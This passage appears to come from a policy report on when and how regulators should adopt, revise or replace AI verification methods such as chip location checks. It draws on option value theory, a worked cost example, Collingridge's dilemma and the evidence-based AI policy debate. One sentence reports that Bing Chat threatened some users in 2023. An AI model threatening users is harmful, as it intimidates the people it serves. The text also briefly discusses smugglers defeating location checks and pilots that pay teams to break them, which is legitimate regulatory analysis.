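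The dates gave suppliers time to plan, but suppliers also learned from the 2011 extension that a date could move. Browser makers had a more effective way to enforce their own dates. In early 2017 the main browsers stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates and began showing a security warning to anyone who visited a site that still used one.

NIST also urges designers to make algorithms easy to swap, a property called cryptographic agility. In an agile system, each message carries a label for the algorithm that produced it. Two computers can compare lists of the algorithms they support and choose the strongest they share. The operator can retire an algorithm by removing it from the list, without changing the rest of the system.

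This only works if operators remove old algorithms. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad, so many programs included a weak option. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many programs kept the weak option. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers and servers into using it. An AI chip that supported two location checks would have the same weakness if a smuggler could make it use the older one.

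### How rarely agencies plan to learn

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that regularly updated their rules as knowledge improved. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining a rule and systematically gather new evidence for that review. Only five of 32 reported initiatives qualified.

More than half of the initiatives failed an earlier test, because the researchers could not confirm that they had happened or had changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies gathered evidence or changed rules, but did not do both. The highway safety agency NHTSA, for example, published studies of how well its old rules worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

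The 32 initiatives came from an informal search, so five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of the rate across American regulation. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers started with programmes that someone had already described as reviewing their rules.

The EPA's review of its limits on air pollutants is the best developed of the five. Congress requires a review every five years, but the EPA has missed that schedule, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Still, the reviews changed what the agency measured. It at first limited the total amount of particles in the air. When studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, it switched to particles below 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those below 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews.

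According to McCray and colleagues, scheduled reviews encourage research on rules, because few people will pay to study a rule they believe is permanent. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. For example, when an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to change its requirements. The responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of the board's recommendations across all forms of transport.

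In the three most prominent programmes, the pressure for this arrangement came from outside the agency. Agency officials told the researchers that their budgets hardly covered work on new rules, let alone old ones. Agencies may also worry that reopening a rule will make them look weak or encourage firms to delay compliance. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a later conference on extending the approach to fields such as self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

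### Why American rules are slow to change

An agency that wants to change a rule usually has to repeat much of the work of writing it. The agency publishes a proposal, answers the important comments, often analyses costs and benefits for the White House, and defends the result in court. Dickinson draws on a 1992 article by the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, who blamed this burden on the procedures, required analyses and outside reviews that Congress, presidents and courts had added over the years.

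Repealing a rule is not much easier. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected NHTSA's attempt to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not properly explained the change. Requiring an explanation protects the public from arbitrary reversals, but it also means an agency needs good evidence to abandon a method that no longer works.

Congress's audit office, GAO, found that US workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years to develop on average, and that one took 19. A 2010 study of a much larger set of federal rules, by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, suggests that these are extreme cases, since it found that agencies still issued many rules fairly quickly. The two findings are compatible because most rules are routine. A new verification method for AI would probably resemble the workplace standards more, since it would be technically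 complicated and some affected companies could afford to sue.

### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to change methods without changing the rule. A government would decide what outcome it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency and choose their own methods, so one that invented a better check could use it as soon as the government was satisfied with the results.

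Their main example is the risk that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers of the most advanced models must hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would license companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model did not give terrorists significant help. The group would raise its expectations as testing improved, without a legislature having to name a test.

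AI companies would choose their own regulators and might prefer lenient ones. Hadfield and Clark accept this risk, but argue that a regulator's licence would depend on its results, so the government could suspend or revoke it if the regulator was too lenient with its clients. Officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and the regulators would have an incentive to expose rivals that cheated.

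Hadfield and Clark also warn that a regulatory market would fail in the same way as two earlier systems if the government did not pay for proper oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to supervise the checks it let Boeing carry out itself.

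Their reply works best when bad results appear quickly. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but disasters involving AI and biological weapons would, one hopes, be extremely rare. If a strict regulator kept the chance of such a disaster at 1% a year and a lenient one let it rise to 3%, the strict regulator would have a 95% chance of seeing no disasters in five years, and the lenient one 86%. The government could hardly tell them apart by results, so its experts would have to judge the tests directly. They would then need much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

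Another difficulty is that there are few leading AI developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. With about five leading developers, a private regulator that lost one client might lose a fifth of the market, and that risk would make it hard for the regulator to be strict. The proposal therefore seems better suited to the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring or banking than to the few that build the most advanced models.

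### What frequent revision costs

Any procedure that makes revision easier also makes planning harder for companies. Suppose a company buys monitoring equipment for €12 million and expects to use it for six years, at a cost of €2 million a year. If the regulator requires a different method every two years and the old equipment has no other use, the cost rises to €6 million a year. A large company may be able to afford this, but a small one might leave the market. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would prefer "a poorly conceived rule" to one that changed and upset their business plans.

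Revision can also penalise firms that comply early. When the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, a company that had prepared for the original August 2026 deadline had spent its money 16 months sooner than necessary, while a competitor that had waited lost nothing. A US appeals court had the same concern in 1973, when Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors on emissions. Companies that have seen this happen may delay their preparations next time.

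Each reopening also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. A trade association can usually send experts to every review, whereas a consumer group may be able to afford only one. McCray and colleagues suggest this may be why public-interest groups rarely campaign for regular reviews, even of rules they consider too weak. They might win a stricter rule in one review and lose it in the next. A review limited to a single number or test would limit what they could lose, but it could not correct a rule that measured the wrong thing.

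## Weighing early adoption against waiting

Changing methods often is expensive, so a regulator that has only a mediocre verification method may want to wait for a better one. But violations go undetected while it waits. Economists use the concept of option value to compare these drawbacks.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Suppose developing the land would be worth 60, and preserving it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. Someone who had to decide today for good would develop it, because 60 is more than the average value of preservation, 50. If they could find out first, they would preserve the land if that proved to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 80. The extra 20 is the option value of leaving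 the land alone for now. Developing it today gives up that value, so it makes sense only if the earlier income is worth more than 20.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company considering a new factory can build now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A regulator gains no option value from waiting if it learns nothing in that time or loses its power to act.

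### A worked example

Suppose a rule will last five years, and violations would do 100 of harm a year if nobody detected any of them. The regulator has two methods now and may get a third (all the figures are invented, and could be in millions of euros):

| Method | Violations caught | Harm left each year | Cost to install | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measure | 30% | 70 | 0 | Now |
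| Method A | 60% | 40 | 10 | Now |
| Method B | 90% | 10 | 10 | After one year, with probability *p* |

If B has not arrived after one year, it never will. A regulator that already uses A can replace it with B, but has to pay a switching cost on top of the 10 it costs to install B. Over the remaining four years, B would reduce the harm by 120, from 160 to 40, so replacing A is worthwhile only if the switching cost is below 110.

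If the switching cost is 150, a regulator that adopts A will keep it for all five years. It pays 10 once to adopt A, and the harm is 40 each year, so the total is 210.

Waiting leads to 70 of harm in the first year. If B arrives, the regulator then pays 10 to install it, and there is 10 of harm in each of the four remaining years, for a total of 120. If B doesn't arrive, the regulator installs A a year late and the total is 240. The expected total from waiting is therefore 240 − 120*p*, which is less than 210 if *p* is above 0.25.

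If the switching cost is only 20, a regulator that adopts A will replace it when B arrives. It pays 10 for A, suffers 40 of harm in the first year, pays 30 to change to B and suffers 40 of harm over the last four years, for a total of 120. If B never arrives, the total is 210 as before. The expected cost of adopting A is 210 − 90*p*, which is lower than the cost of waiting whenever *p* is below 1.

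| Chance that B arrives | Adopt A, switching cost 150 | Adopt A, switching cost 20 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 | 201 | 228 |
| 25% | 210 | 187.5 | 210 |
| 50% | 210 | 165 | 180 |
| 80% | 210 | 138 | 144 |

Suppose the company developing B puts B's chances at 80% and a sceptical engineer puts them at 10%. With a switching cost of 150, the right choice depends on whom the regulator believes. If it waits and the engineer was right, it loses 18 compared with adopting A. If it adopts A and the company was right, it loses 66 compared with waiting. With a switching cost of 20, the regulator should adopt A whichever of them is right. Making A easy to replace can therefore matter more than forecasting B accurately.

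Adopting A immediately reduces harm in the first year from 70 to 40, a guaranteed gain of 30. If B arrives, the regulator has wasted the 10 it spent on A and must pay the switching cost, *s*. As long as *s* is below 110, adopting A is better when 30 is greater than *p* × (10 + *s*), where *p* is the probability that B arrives. With a switching cost of 50, for example, adopting A is better if *p* is below 50%.

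The example also shows the value of choosing a method after learning whether B will arrive. With a switching cost of 150 and *p* at 50%, waiting costs 180 because the regulator can still install A if B fails to arrive. If the regulator had to choose today which method to use for the last four years, planning to install A a year late would cost 240. Planning on B would cost 235 on average, because the regulator would be stuck with the interim measure for all five years if B never came. Learning first therefore lowers the cost of waiting by 55. Without it, the regulator should adopt A now for 210.

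A more effective interim measure can reverse the result. If the interim measure caught 55% of violations instead of 30%, adopting A immediately would gain only 5 in the first year. Even with a switching cost of 20, waiting would then be better whenever *p* was above about 17%, so the regulator would need a forecast after all.

### Where the model is too simple

The regulator can make only a rough estimate of *p* from past cases, because each new verification method is different, and the people who know most about a method often have an interest in the answer. They may even disagree about whether it is available yet, as safety campaigners and the US highway agency do about alcohol sensors in cars. In the model, the regulator waits once and then knows whether B has arrived. But B's developers might promise it for next year every year, and if the regulator kept believing them, the harm would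 reach 350, more than the total in any row of the table.

The model also assumes that adopting A does not affect B's chances, but adoption could reduce them if investors saw that A's supplier had taken the market. Suppose the switching cost is 20, and B has an 80% chance if the regulator waits but only a 20% chance if it adopts A. Adopting A then costs 192 on average and waiting costs 144, so waiting is better even though A would be easy to replace.

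Adopting A can also make B more likely, for instance if engineers learn from A's failures. With a switching cost of 50 and a 60% chance of B, adopting A costs 174 and waiting costs 168. If adopting A raised the chance of B to 80%, it would cost 162, which is less than waiting.

How regulators learn is just as important. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines the opposite case, in which regulators discover the harms of AI only when people use it. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year, with a 40% chance that it also does 30 of damage a year. In the first year, society loses 2 on average. But if a year of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful,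 and a year of waiting does not, society can stop using it in the bad case and keep gaining 10 in the good one. The second year is then worth 6 on average, so adopting immediately is worth 4 over the two years.

If society can't stop using the technology, it faces a 40% chance of a net loss of 20 in the second year, and the expected result over the two years is a loss of 4. Gans therefore favours early adoption most strongly when it is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually, but Gans notes that they assume society learns as time passes rather than by using the technology.

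These papers are about AI itself, but the same distinction applies to verification methods. A laboratory can measure a location check's accuracy before the check is deployed, but a regulator learns how smugglers attack it mainly once smugglers have a reason to try. As a compromise, a regulator could run a pilot, testing location checks on a few thousand chips and paying a team to defeat them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a way to gain knowledge while keeping the later decision open. Waiting also keeps that decision open, but it builds no ability to use the technology.

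Finally, harm can be as irreversible as spending on equipment. With a switching cost of 150 and *p* at 50%, waiting is 30 cheaper than adopting A. Suppose the additional violations during the first year let thieves copy a dangerous AI model, and nobody can recall the copy. If the theft caused more than 30 of further harm in later years, adopting A would be better. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate exercise with the same trade-off. In that exercise, waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden, lasting damage favour early action.

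### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a broader form of the problem in 1980. Early on, people can still control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

An AI regulator can face this dilemma twice, first with AI and then with the method it uses to check AI. When it chooses a way to check where AI chips are located, it doesn't yet know how smugglers will attack that method. By the time it finds out, the method may already be built into millions of chips.

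Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma of control, and Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging with them. He recommended choices whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, an option with low fixed costs is safer because less money is lost if it fails. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, even if that meant losing some economies of scale.

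In the worked example, this means choosing a method with a low switching cost, which made the forecast unnecessary. It would favour a device on a data centre's network over a compulsory circuit in every chip. If the more flexible method is also weaker, the regulator has to count the additional harm it leaves each year.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but less severe than its strongest versions suggest. Since the 1970s, the United States and other industrial democracies have controlled many risks from new technologies, especially when the harm arose in a familiar way. A new engine may be hard to understand, for example, but it emits pollutants that chemists already know how to measure. Controls often came late but then caught up. The article argues that control is likely to be harder for loosely defined technologies, such as AI, whose harms depend on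 how people use them.

Regulators who adopt early are less likely to check the wrong thing with location checks than with capability tests. Chip smuggling is a fairly familiar kind of problem, since customs officers have long dealt with goods that end up in the wrong country, but there is much less agreement about what a test of dangerous capabilities should measure. However, location checks may be harder to correct, because a bad circuit is much harder to replace than a bad test.

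### How much evidence to wait for

In 2024 this became a public dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer observed that many people who demanded evidence-based policy already doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

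In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued more carefully that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because major legislation without a clear understanding of those risks could do more harm than good. This fits the worked example well. The harder a decision is to reverse, the more a regulator should want to know beforehand. The argument is much weaker against a cheap measure that officials can easily withdraw.

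Others would wait longer. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies option value to AI bills, arguing that a legislature that waits can still act later, when it knows where the problems are. AI would still be regulated in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, in addition to general powers to protect consumers and recall products. Dickinson adds that lawmakers can't gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write good technical rules, so they tend to write answers into law before the questions are settled. The International Center for Law & Economics would require expiry dates and regular reviews for any AI rules that agencies adopt.

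In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that waiting won't necessarily produce the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents might be used against them in lawsuits. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a record of success can mislead them. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for instance, flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

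Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that every request for evidence is insincere. They also complain that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose. The article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the argument about committal policy should be judged on its merits.

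Their strongest point builds on Fisher's condition that waiting has option value only if the decision maker learns. If companies hold the evidence and have reasons not to share it, a legislature may know little more in three years than it does today. Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, which they call process regulation. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring a nutrition label is the second. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce information.

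Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for registration, incident reporting and monitoring, but Casper and colleagues criticise them for not saying what regulators should do to achieve these.

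Opponents say that reports cost money and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. They regard the risk that registration burdens the wrong companies as "practically negligible". Reuel and colleagues, however, warn that badly designed registration or disclosure rules could burden research and favour large companies over small ones. The cost probably depends on how much a developer has to report and how many developers the rule covers.

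Process regulation is too broad a category for verification methods. A law requiring a location circuit in every advanced chip would count as a process rule because it would not forbid any use of AI, yet it could be extremely hard to reverse. By contrast, a legislature could lift a temporary ban on some use of AI in a single vote. Some of the 15 measures, such as labels on AI-generated content and outside risk assessments, also need unfinished methods. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found no evaluations for many kinds of risk. The case for acting now is much stronger for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology.

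Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept much of the case against premature rules. Their examples include the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete, and SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

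But they don't conclude that governments should simply wait. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late. This is a serious problem for Rinehart's argument, because an option is worthless to a government that can't use it. Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and detection requires verification methods that somebody has to develop in advance.

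Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Their argument depends on the assumption that AI might transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. A shortage of qualified people may also limit how much money can be spent usefully. A government that rejects their assumption can still justify a smaller budget. In the worked example with a switching cost of 150, research that raised B's chances from 25% to 50% would reduce the expected cost from 210 to 180, so it would be worth up to 30.
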